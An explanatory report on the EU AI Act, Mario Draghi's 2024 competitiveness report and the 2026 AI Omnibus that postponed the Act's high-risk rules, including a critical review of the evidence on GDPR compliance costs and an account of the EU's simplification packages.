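# The Draghi competitiveness agenda and the EU's 2026 simplification of the AI Act

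## What are the AI Act, the Draghi report and an EU omnibus?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. Before the last stages arrived, the EU amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus postpones the Act's strictest product rules to December 2027 and August 2028, lightens several other duties and adds a ban. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, announced a provisional deal on its content on 7 May 2026. Parliament and the Council then formally approved the Omnibus, and it became law on 27 July 2026.

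The amendment is part of a wider drive to simplify EU legislation, prompted in large part by a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the Commission (the EU's executive), asked Draghi for the report in September 2023. He presented it on 9 September 2024. It covers the European economy as a whole, including digital regulation.

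### What the AI Act covers

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. Roughly, a system is the finished tool somebody uses, and a model is the engine inside it. The rules for a system depend mostly on how it is used, so the same text-analysis software can carry heavy duties when it ranks job applicants and almost none when it files invoices.

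The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

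High-risk AI systems are the tier below the banned practices. Companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The AI Omnibus postpones these duties, and most of the argument over the amendment concerns them. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

One route is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as sorting CVs for a recruiter, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The worry is that a person loses a job or a loan because of an automated judgement that nobody can explain or check, so a use can be listed even if it involves no dangerous machine.

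The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws covering goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product's own law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives the example of an AI component in a surgical robot. The robot's manufacturer must already follow the EU's medical device rules, and the AI Act adds further requirements for the same machine. This is why manufacturers' complaints about overlapping rules mostly concern Annex I.

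Lighter duties cover transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and companies that offer generative AI must mark its output as artificial. Systems outside these groups, such as spam filters, face almost no specific obligations, but every company that supplies or professionally uses AI must take some steps to support its staff's understanding of it ("AI literacy" in the Act).

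The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. They include the large language models behind OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the products of the French company Mistral. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; Parliament and the Council added it during negotiations. The chapter's duties apply to the model's developer, whatever customers later build with the model. If the developer turns its model into a hiring tool, it must also meet the high-risk rules for that tool.

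Obligations under the Act also depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the legal definitions. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The firm that sells the CV-sorting software is the provider, and the employer that runs applications through it is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. Most of the high-risk requirements fall on providers, since they are the ones who can change how the system works.

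### Why technical standards matter

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law does not set a number. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, turn these requirements into specifications that engineers can build to and test against. Companies do not have to use them, but if a provider does, authorities presume that its product meets the matching requirements. A provider without a standard to follow has to work out for itself what the law requires, and risks getting it wrong.

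The harmonised standards for the AI Act came late. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The others were still in development then.

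### The original timetable

EU law distinguishes between entry into force, when a text becomes law, and application, when people have to obey a given part of it. The whole AI Act entered into force at once, but under the original Article 113 it was to apply in four steps.

| Original date | What was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices; general provisions, including AI literacy |
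| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; national and EU supervisory bodies; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties and the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The steps of February and August 2025 went ahead as planned. The August 2026 step went ahead without its largest part, the high-risk rules, because the AI Omnibus had taken effect six days earlier and postponed them. The Omnibus did not delay the bans or the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied.

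### How the EU makes and amends a law

Amending an EU law takes the same steps as making one. The Council of the EU describes them in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Commission writes a proposal and sends it to Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each may change the text. In the Council, national experts work through the technical detail and the member states' ambassadors handle the more political questions until the governments reach a common position. In Parliament, one or more committees prepare a report and all members then vote on it. The law passes only if both institutions approve an identical text.

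They usually agree on that text in a trilogue, an informal negotiation between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Trilogues get the headlines because the compromises are made there, but they cannot adopt laws. Parliament and the Council must still formally approve the deal. Parliament votes first, and the law passes if the Council then accepts Parliament's position. Deals rarely fail at this stage, but a company that had rewritten its compliance plans on 8 May 2026 would have been relying on a political agreement that was not yet law.

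The AI Omnibus followed this path quickly after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, and their negotiators reached the provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The signed text is dated 8 July, so some official pages give that as the adoption date. It was finally published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July. Because the AI Act and the AI Omnibus are both regulations, they bind companies directly in every member state, whereas a directive, the other main type of EU law, would need national legislation first.

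### What an omnibus is

An omnibus is a bill that amends existing laws, often several at once. The European Commission uses the word for packages of such bills, usually within one policy area, and says the approach keeps the changes efficient and coherent. It presented the first package, on companies' sustainability reporting, on 26 February 2025. By the end of June 2026 there were twelve, on subjects including farm subsidies, chemicals and tyre labels.

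The seventh is the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, which contains two bills. The AI Omnibus, officially titled "Digital Omnibus on AI", amends the AI Act and EU laws on civil aviation and machinery. The data omnibus would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data) and rules on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the data omnibus, so the GDPR changes often reported alongside the AI Omnibus are still only proposals. Niestadt's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes both bills as part of a broader digital package that also includes a data strategy and a plan for electronic business wallets.

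The EU can legally amend a law in force even if some of its duties do not yet apply. Parliament and the Council can move a date of application by the same procedure they used to set it. Postponing a date this way is known in Brussels as "stopping the clock", and they had done it before. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of the omnibus packages records that in July 2025 the Council adopted a law delaying checks on battery supply chains by two years, a month before companies would have had to carry them out. Later that year a similar measure postponed new labelling rules for chemicals to 2028.

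The Commission's case for reopening the AI Act was that a staged start lets lawmakers learn from the early stages before the later ones apply. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 repeats this argument and adds that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities and assessment bodies. These failures of preparation suggest that companies could not comply on time, but they are weak evidence on whether the high-risk duties are themselves too heavy, because no company had yet had to meet them.

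The postponement had to become law before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. Otherwise the Annex III rules would have started to apply automatically, with no harmonised standards in place. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council knew this, and Parliament's announcement of the May deal, which PubAffairs Bruxelles republished in *AI Act*, gave 2 August as the deadline. The final text also shortened the usual wait between publication and entry into force. The AI Omnibus entered into force on the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency", whereas the AI Act had done so on the twentieth. With the ordinary interval, the AI Omnibus would have missed the deadline by more than a week.

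### Chronology, September 2024 to July 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Draghi presents the report on European competitiveness |
| 8 November 2024 | EU leaders issue the Budapest declaration on competitiveness |
| January 2025 | The Commission presents the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan that builds on the Draghi report |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight bans start to apply |
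| 26 February 2025 | The Commission presents the first omnibus package, on sustainability rules |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus and the data omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position on the AI Omnibus |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
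| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |

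## What did Draghi say about Europe's digital rules, and how strong was his evidence?

Most of Draghi's report covers subjects other than digital law, including energy, defence, skills and finance. He presents digital rules as one of several reasons why Europe has produced so few large technology companies. The European Commission published the report in two parts. Part A sets out the strategy. Part B covers ten industries and five broader policies, and contains most of the detail on the GDPR and the AI Act.

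### From the productivity gap to regulation

Draghi's argument starts with income. He finds that the EU's GDP per person, adjusted for price differences, was 31% below the US figure in 2002 and 34% below it at the time of writing. He attributes about 70% of that gap to lower productivity, roughly how much a worker produces in an hour. European productivity rose from 22% of the US level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%.

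Draghi attributes the reversal to the internet. Europe founded few of the companies that grew out of it, and its other businesses were slow to adopt what those companies sold. His main evidence is a breakdown of productivity growth by industry from 2000 to 2019. Outside computer manufacturing and the information and communication industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in a group of ten EU countries. Draghi regards even that difference as close to zero, because the EU as a whole grew slightly faster than those ten countries. He adds that the method may understate the role of technology, since American banks and professional firms also gained a lot from digital tools.

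This accounting exercise shows which industries account for the gap, but not why those industries are small in Europe. Draghi attributes their size to what he calls a static industrial structure. Carmakers have dominated Europe's top three spenders on research and innovation for two decades, while in the US the lead passed from cars and drugs to software and hardware, and then to digital services. No EU company worth more than €100 billion was started from scratch in the past fifty years, but all six US companies worth more than €1 trillion were.

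New European firms, he argues, meet obstacles at every stage of their growth, and most of these have little to do with digital law.

| Barrier | Figures in the report |
|---|---|
| Capital | The EU accounts for 5% of the venture capital funds raised worldwide, the US for 52% |
| Fragmented market | Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that later passed a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad |
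| Energy | EU companies pay two to three times the US price for electricity |
| Skills | The EU produces about 850 science, technology, engineering and maths graduates a year per million inhabitants, the US more than 1,100 |
| Public research money | Governments in the EU spend about as much as the US relative to GDP, but only a tenth of it at EU level |

Draghi treats these barriers as connected. He suspects that Europe's lack of venture capital, often blamed for its lack of large technology firms, is also partly a result of it: a start-up that faces different rules in each country has weaker prospects, so it seeks less money, or seeks it in America and then moves there. This matters for judging his case because a regulatory problem could then show up in the statistics as a shortage of investment.

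### The complaints about the GDPR and the AI Act

In Part A, Draghi writes that "the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation" and cites around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He says many EU laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example is the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, not the Act's high-risk rules, which the AI Omnibus later postponed.

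Draghi is milder about the two laws in Part B. He calls their ambitions "commendable" but warns that their complexity, and the risk of overlaps and inconsistencies between them, could hold back European AI developers. Companies unsure what the law requires might miss the early stages of a technology in which the first to succeed take most of the market. He sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, yet he wants the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". He relies largely on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, to achieve both.

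He refers readers to the governance chapter for details of the overlaps. That chapter's case studies cover sustainability reporting, the GDPR and packaging waste, but not the AI Act, and it does not name any article of the Act that clashes with an article of the GDPR. Later work gives the complaint more support. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues judged each of the digital laws well targeted on its own but found that together they create significant complexity. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues in *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) that one reason for this is that lawmakers often avoid choosing between conflicting goals, such as a thriving data economy and strict data protection, so the Commission and the regulators have to choose during enforcement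 and firms cannot predict the result.

Draghi is more specific about the GDPR, and much of his complaint is that member states apply it differently. The regulation lets them set their own rules in 15 areas. The age at which children can consent to the use of their data ranges from 13 in Belgium to 16 in Germany. Germany also has 16 data protection authorities. Draghi describes much of this as "gold-plating", meaning national requirements that go beyond EU law. National justice ministers were aware of such criticism in December 2023, but they resisted further harmonisation and defended some variation in areas such as employment where national law sets its own conditions.

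His last complaint is that complying with a law costs small companies more relative to their revenue, and the GDPR makes few exceptions for them. For example, companies with fewer than 250 employees do not have to keep records of their data processing unless they process personal data regularly, but any firm with a payroll arguably does. Draghi concludes that only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply with all the EU's digital rules. On this view, rules meant to restrain American technology giants can end up protecting them from European competitors.

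### What he proposed

The proposals on rules are mostly about how the EU makes and enforces law. Draghi recommended that:

- a Commission vice-president for simplification should oversee a review of all existing EU law, lasting at least six months, before each new Commission proposes anything
- the Commission, Parliament, the Council and member states should all use one method to estimate what a law costs
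- the Commission should postpone initiatives that are especially harmful to innovation or to small firms
- small mid-caps, companies just above the SME limits, should receive some of the relief that SMEs get.

He also urged the Commission to carry out its announced 25% cut in reporting duties, and to cut them by up to 50% for SMEs.

On AI, he asked for national sandboxes to work the same way across the EU and for a fast review of the main AI rules, perhaps every three years, because the technology makes them obsolete. He also wanted simpler GDPR rules, particularly for SMEs, uniform enforcement, and an end to overlaps with the AI Act. None of these proposals called for delaying the Act. Some would give Brussels more power, since enforcing the GDPR uniformly requires national authorities to give up some discretion.

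Draghi's investment proposals are far larger. He estimated that the EU needs at least €750 billion to €800 billion of additional investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of its 2023 GDP. He compared this with Marshall Plan aid after the Second World War, which came to 1–2% of GDP a year. The sum covers decarbonisation and defence as well as digital technology. To raise it, he proposed joining up Europe's national capital markets, channelling more household savings into pension funds, and issuing common EU debt for joint projects. He also wanted to double the EU's research programme to €200 billion over seven years, give start-ups more access to public supercomputers, and fund AI models for ten industries, from cars to healthcare.

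Simulations by the Commission and the International Monetary Fund suggested that an investment push of this size would raise output by about 6% within 15 years. Draghi gives no comparable estimate for simplifying digital rules. This difference matters because lawmakers can amend a regulation without raising the €750 billion needed for the investment.

### The September 2025 speech

Draghi was more impatient a year later, when he and von der Leyen opened a conference on the Commission's progress on 16 September 2025 (European Commission, *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*). According to Euronews (2025), he said that training AI models takes vast amounts of public web data, and that legal uncertainty about using it causes costly delays. He also said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with their American peers. The Commission had so far offered only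 easier record-keeping and some relief for mid-sized companies, and he called its plans for broader reform "still vague".

Draghi wanted a radical simplification of the GDPR and called for pausing the AI Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. MLex reported both demands in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*. Euronews noted that Draghi did not criticise the codes of practice for general-purpose models, although he had used such models as his example of overregulation in 2024.

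The speech went further than the report by calling for a pause. The report had asked for regular reviews of AI rules and the removal of overlaps. A pause made some sense because the high-risk rules for sensitive uses were due in less than eleven months and companies still had no harmonised standards. But the reason he gave is awkward, because a pause would also delay the experience that could provide evidence of the drawbacks. Sandboxes and voluntary trials can supply some of that evidence, though firms that volunteer may not be typical.

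### Where the cost figures come from

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) is the best study behind Draghi's figures. It uses seven years of records from one global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR. Any divergence between the two groups measures the law's effect if they would otherwise have followed parallel trends. EU firms ended up storing 26% less data and processing 15% less than the US firms. Draghi cites both figures and attributes them to compliance costs.

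Demirer and colleagues estimated those costs indirectly, using a model of how firms combine data with computing power to work out how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to cut back as they did. The version revised in February 2026 puts the increase at 22%, close to the "about 20 per cent" in Draghi's speech. Demirer and colleagues also calculated that this raised total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms pay for.

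Draghi's report makes that distinction easy to miss. A footnote gives a "cost increase due to GDPR compliance" of up to 24% in data-intensive industries such as software and 18% in manufacturing and services. Since the total effect is well under 1%, those percentages must refer to the cost of data, not the cost of running a software company. The 26% fall in storage is also not purely a loss, because some of it is an intended result of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

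Draghi's figures for compliance costs are weaker. He reports costs of "up to EUR 500,000" for SMEs, citing Statista's chart *Share of European small businesses spending on compliance* (2019). The chart draws on a survey of 716 small-business leaders in Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Ireland, which the compliance website GDPR.eu published as *Millions of small businesses aren’t GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019). It groups their answers into spending ranges, and 27% of companies said they had spent between €1,000 and €10,000. The €500,000 figure is therefore an upper limit, far above what many small firms reported spending. The survey also found that many businesses were not yet compliant, so their reported spending leaves out part of the cost of complying.

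The report puts the cost of GDPR compliance for large organisations at "up to EUR 10 million". Its footnote cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. The report therefore presents planned spending in pounds as a cost in euros. The same footnote includes a more useful estimate by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY, which put the average for a large company at €1.3 million to comply, then €1.1 million a year. That estimate was also a forecast, since it dates from November 2017, six months before the GDPR started to apply.

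The counts of laws and regulators are even weaker evidence of cost. Draghi took the 100 laws from a factsheet by Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, and the 270 regulators from research by Cullen International (2024), a firm that tracks telecoms and digital regulation. The 270 regulators average ten for each of the 27 EU countries. A start-up that sells only in Portugal will never deal with most of them, although one that wants to sell across the EU may deal with quite a few.

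Draghi also compares the around 13,000 acts the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at the federal level in the US. Only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure, as the AI Act did. More than 5,700 were implementing acts, which settle how an existing law works in practice. The US figure covers what Congress passed but leaves out the rules that federal agencies write, which serve much the same purpose as implementing acts. Draghi concedes that differences between the two systems prevent a direct comparison.

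Draghi also acknowledges that the EU has no agreed way to measure the total burden of its rules, and that few studies compare that burden with other regions. The chapter's estimate of the EU's overall administrative burden, €150 billion a year or 1.3% of GDP, dates from 2014, before the GDPR existed, and covers every kind of law. He adds that such calculations hardly consider the benefits of regulation.

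### Do digital rules explain the productivity gap?

The laws that the EU set out to simplify in 2025 cannot have caused Europe to start falling behind, because that happened in the mid-1990s, two decades before them. The GDPR started to apply in May 2018, and the AI Act became law in August 2024, a month before Draghi presented the report. His breakdown of productivity growth ends in 2019, so it covers less than two years of the GDPR and none of the AI Act. Even Meta, the youngest of the six American giants, was founded before either law, in 2004. Europe did have an earlier data protection directive, from 1995, and older rules on employment or bankruptcy may well have mattered.

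The rules could still have widened the productivity gap since 2018, but their measured effect is small. Europe's productivity is more than 20% below America's, while the study Draghi relies on for the GDPR finds that production costs rose by 0.6% at most. Costs and productivity are different measures, and the study covers firms that already used the cloud, so it misses any that were never founded because the rules looked too daunting. Even so, for the rules to have widened the gap much, those missing firms would have to account for a large part of the effect.

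Other experts give more weight to causes besides digital law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book on technology regulation Draghi cites, points to the difficulty of building a single market out of countries with 24 official languages, different political cultures and unequal incomes. Tech Policy Press notes that Draghi's report omits these cultural differences. Even if the EU repealed all its digital laws, a start-up in Tallinn that wanted to sell in Italy would still have to translate its product and learn how Italians shop.

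Economists who share much of Draghi's diagnosis also rank regulation beside or below other causes. Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024) agrees that the digital lag explains most of Europe's productivity slowdown. It lists high compliance costs, poor use of data and too little private investment in start-ups as contributing factors. The think tank ECIPE is a sharp critic of EU digital law, yet its *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* names insufficient investment as the main reason Europe's technology sector is weak, with regulation as a further "key factor".

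The company surveys in Draghi's report do not establish whether regulation is a bigger obstacle to investment than skills shortages or energy prices, because companies cite all three at similar rates. In one survey from 2023, 61% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment. Almost 60% described a lack of skills as a major barrier. For energy prices, Part A of the report gives a share of about half, while Part B gives around 60%. The surveys also do not measure how much more companies would invest if an obstacle were removed.

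The best reply on Draghi's behalf is that the investment and regulation explanations are compatible, because rules that lower expected returns will drive some investment away. Berggren (2025), in *Making the EU’s digital regulatory reset count*, cites a supporting review of evidence by Sweden's National Board of Trade. After the GDPR, the profit margins of data-intensive EU firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of their US counterparts, and venture capital funding for technology firms fell. ECIPE adds that the law hurt Europe's trade in digital services and led to a significant drop in data-related American investment.

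Studies of websites reached similar results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, includes research by Goldberg and colleagues, who found in data from the software company Adobe that page views and online sales fell 12% after the GDPR. Part of that fall may reflect visitors who refused tracking and so were not counted. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) attributes the loss of traffic mainly to limits on using personal data to find new visitors and to people's greater awareness of privacy, rather than to irritating consent banners. Smaller sites and those offering entertainment lost the most, and the losses grew as regulators began to enforce the law. This is good support for Draghi's claim that the burden falls disproportionately on small firms.

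The evidence that the GDPR has hurt some European businesses is fairly strong, particularly for small and data-intensive ones. None of these studies estimates how much of the productivity gap with America comes from digital rules, but their findings suggest a modest share. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) similarly recommends better regulation but warns that regulatory reform alone will not make Europe competitive.

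Draghi's case is stronger about the future than about the past. If the first companies to succeed in AI take most of the market, a delay of a year or two could cost Europe far more than compliance does, and studies of the years before 2019 would not detect that loss. But this argument assumes that rules are what holds European developers back, and Draghi's own figures suggest that the constraint is funding. In 2023 investors put an estimated $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU and $68 billion in the US.

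For the AI Act's high-risk rules, the case rests almost entirely on analogy with the GDPR, but the two laws impose different requirements. Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for sorting CVs has to test and document its product, and we can infer little from that about how much data it will store. The analogy is closest on enforcement, because the AI Act also relies heavily on national authorities. The 27 countries could come to apply it as unevenly as they have applied the GDPR, and a later start date does not remove that risk.

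## How did the report become a programme of simplification laws?

In March 2023, before it asked Draghi for his report, the Commission set a goal of cutting the cost of reporting to authorities by 25%. Draghi later urged it to meet that goal, which his report tied to a much larger economic argument. EU leaders backed the effort in the Budapest declaration of 8 November 2024, which called for a "simplification revolution" and asked the Commission for concrete proposals in the first half of 2025.

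Von der Leyen's second Commission took office on 1 December 2024. On 29 January 2025 it presented the Competitiveness Compass, its five-year plan for acting on Draghi's recommendations. The plan's three goals are to catch up in innovation, to cut emissions while keeping industry competitive, and to depend less on foreign suppliers. Simplification is one of five supporting policies, alongside a better-integrated single market, finance, skills and closer coordination between national governments. The Commission presented the first omnibus package four weeks after the Compass.

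Draghi had recommended that the Commission first review existing law for at least six months. The Commission instead presented that package within three months of taking office and spread the review over its whole term. It picked its first priorities after consulting companies and other interested groups, including about 200 that had answered a call for evidence in 2023. Acting sooner gave businesses earlier relief, but the Commission was deciding what to cut before it had finished checking how well the laws worked.

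### How the Commission counts administrative burden

The European Commission set out the targets in *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), a policy paper of 11 February. It wants to cut administrative costs by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for SMEs by the end of its term in 2029. Draghi had suggested a cut of up to 50% for SMEs, but only for reporting. The new targets are broader than the 2023 promise because they cover all recurring administrative costs, which include tasks such as keeping records and dealing with inspections as well as reporting.

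The Commission based its savings target on an estimate by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that recurring administrative costs were €150 billion in 2022. A 25% cut therefore means €37.5 billion a year. The Commission describes this as an approximation. Eurostat started from an expert group's 2012 estimates and adjusted them for later trends in the countries that had data. The €150 billion figure is the same round number as the 2014 estimate in Draghi's report, even though the EU adopted the GDPR and many other laws in between. The Commission's paper gives no matching sum for SMEs, which makes the 35% target harder to check.

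Officials estimate the savings from each measure with the EU's standard cost model. In its simplest form, the model multiplies four numbers:

annual cost = hours per task × hourly labour cost × times per year × number of companies

Suppose 50,000 companies must file a form every quarter. Each filing takes four hours of work at €35 an hour, or €140, so each company spends €560 a year and together they spend €28 million. If the EU asks for the form only once a year, the total falls to €7 million, a saving of €21 million. Exempting the 10,000 smallest companies as well saves another €1.4 million. If half the companies had never filed, the real saving would be about half as large, but a calculation that multiplies by every company the law covers would not show this.

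The model is useful for comparing one form with another, but much less useful for judging whether a law is worth having, because it does not count the law's benefits. An exemption from reporting pollution counts as a saving even if residents near a factory lose information they need.

The target also leaves out much of the cost of compliance. For a company that sells CV-sorting software, it covers the administrative cost of writing documentation for an authority, but not the cost of collecting better data or redesigning the software so that a recruiter can override it. The Commission says it will reduce these other costs too where a cheaper method achieves the same purpose, but it has set no target for them. Draghi's complaint about AI was mostly about the cost of uncertainty, which the target also omits. For example, a company may launch a product late because its lawyers cannot agree on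 what the law requires.

The baseline is also for 2022, but some of the savings come from duties that did not apply then. No company had to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2022, so postponing them cannot reduce the €150 billion. Companies could face as much paperwork in 2029 as they did in 2022 even if the Commission's savings add up to its target.

A separate policy, "one in, one out", is supposed to prevent this. When the Commission proposes a law that creates new costs, it tries to remove a similar amount elsewhere, usually in the same policy area. The Commission estimated that its proposals under this policy would bring net savings of €7.3 billion for 2022 and €6.3 billion for 2023. It conceded that some of the measures had not become law and that amendments had reduced the savings from others. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2016 to assess the effects of their own major amendments,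 where appropriate, but the Commission says they do not do so in practice. The savings the Commission announces with a proposal may therefore differ a good deal from what the final law delivers.

### Twelve packages in sixteen months

In February 2025 the European Commission planned at least five omnibus proposals for the year, according to its *Making Europe simpler and faster* (2025). It presented ten packages that year and two more in the first half of 2026. The Council labels them with Roman numerals. In the table, a dash marks a package from which nothing had become law by the end of February 2026.

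| Package | Subject | Proposed | What has become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sustainability reporting, supply-chain checks, carbon border levy | 26 February 2025 | Levy changes in October 2025; main reporting and supply-chain changes in February 2026 |
| II | EU investment programmes | 26 February 2025 | Main changes in October 2025 |
| III | Farm subsidies | 14 May 2025 | Main changes in December 2025 |
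| IV | Small mid-caps, digital product documents | 21 May 2025 | Delay to battery supply-chain checks in July 2025 |
| V | Defence | 17 June 2025 | – |
| VI | Chemicals | 8 July 2025 | Delay to labelling rules in late 2025 |
| VII | Digital | 19 November 2025 | AI Omnibus in July 2026; data omnibus still under negotiation |
| VIII | Environment | 10 December 2025 | – |
| IX | Cars | 16 December 2025 | – |
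| X | Food and feed safety | 16 December 2025 | – |
| XI | Taxation | First half of 2026 | – |
| XII | Energy products | First half of 2026 | – |

The AI Omnibus is therefore one half of Omnibus VII, and many of its methods came from earlier packages. In those packages, lawmakers had already postponed duties and exempted small operators. The European Commission's *Progress on simplification* (2025) reports that about 90% of importers, most of them SMEs, were exempted from the carbon border rules. Exempting an importer of a few tonnes of steel screws is fairly easy to justify, because the largest importers account for nearly all the emissions. Size is a poorer guide to harm in AI, where a ten-person company can sell software that screens a million job applicants.

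The Commission's estimate of the programme's total savings has grown with each round of proposals. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that the first six packages would save more than €8.6 billion a year. By December 2025 its estimate for ten packages was about €14.3 billion, including €4.5 billion from simpler sustainability rules. In August 2026 Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, put the savings from all twelve at €18 billion, according to *Semplificazione, l'UE è a metà dell'opera* (Bonini, 2026). In November the Commission raised the total to more than €22 billion by including other initiatives, according to *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

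That would be nearly 60% of the €37.5 billion target, but it is a forecast by the institution that set the target, and it assumes that Parliament and the Council adopt every package. Orgalim, which represents Europe's engineering and technology manufacturers, calculated in its *Simplification Report* (2026) that the efforts begun in 2025 could save its industries €7.76 billion. But it concluded that the EU was still much better at adding regulatory costs than at removing them.

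### Small mid-caps

Many EU laws exempt SMEs from duties or give them lighter ones. To qualify as an SME, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company that outgrows these limits for two years in a row loses its SME status and the relief that comes with it. EU law then mostly applies the same rules to a firm with 260 employees as to a multinational with 100,000.

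A growing company has a reason to hesitate before hiring, because ten more employees may bring reporting duties that require a compliance officer. The Compass took up Draghi's idea of relief for companies just above the size limits and promised a new category for them.

The Commission created the small mid-cap category on 21 May 2025 in Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099. It covers companies that are no longer SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Each limit is three times the SME limit. The Commission estimated that about 38,000 companies in the EU qualify.

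A recommendation is not binding, so the category has no effect until a law uses it. Omnibus IV, which the Commission presented on the same day, was the first package to include it. It would extend SME relief to small mid-caps in eight laws, on subjects from batteries to financial markets. One of them is the GDPR, whose exemption from record-keeping Draghi had criticised as nearly useless. The Commission proposed to raise the exemption's limit from 250 employees to 750 and to require records only for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A company would then no longer lose the exemption by running an ordinary payroll. Later packages reused the category, and the AI Omnibus extended some of the AI Act's SME relief to small mid-caps.

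The new category mostly moves the jump in duties from 250 employees to 750. Fewer companies are near the new limit, and those that reach it have more money and staff to cope, so the change should still help. However, each extension also reduces the number of companies that a protective rule covers in full. That is unlikely to hurt anyone if the rule concerns payroll records, but it might if the rule requires checks on a dangerous product.

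### The Digital Omnibus package

In February 2025 the Commission described a digital package that was mainly about cybersecurity reports and data sharing. The Commission announced no plan to amend the AI Act, which appeared only in a footnote listing digital laws whose effect on businesses it would assess. By 19 November the package had grown to include the AI Omnibus and a substantial revision of the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029.

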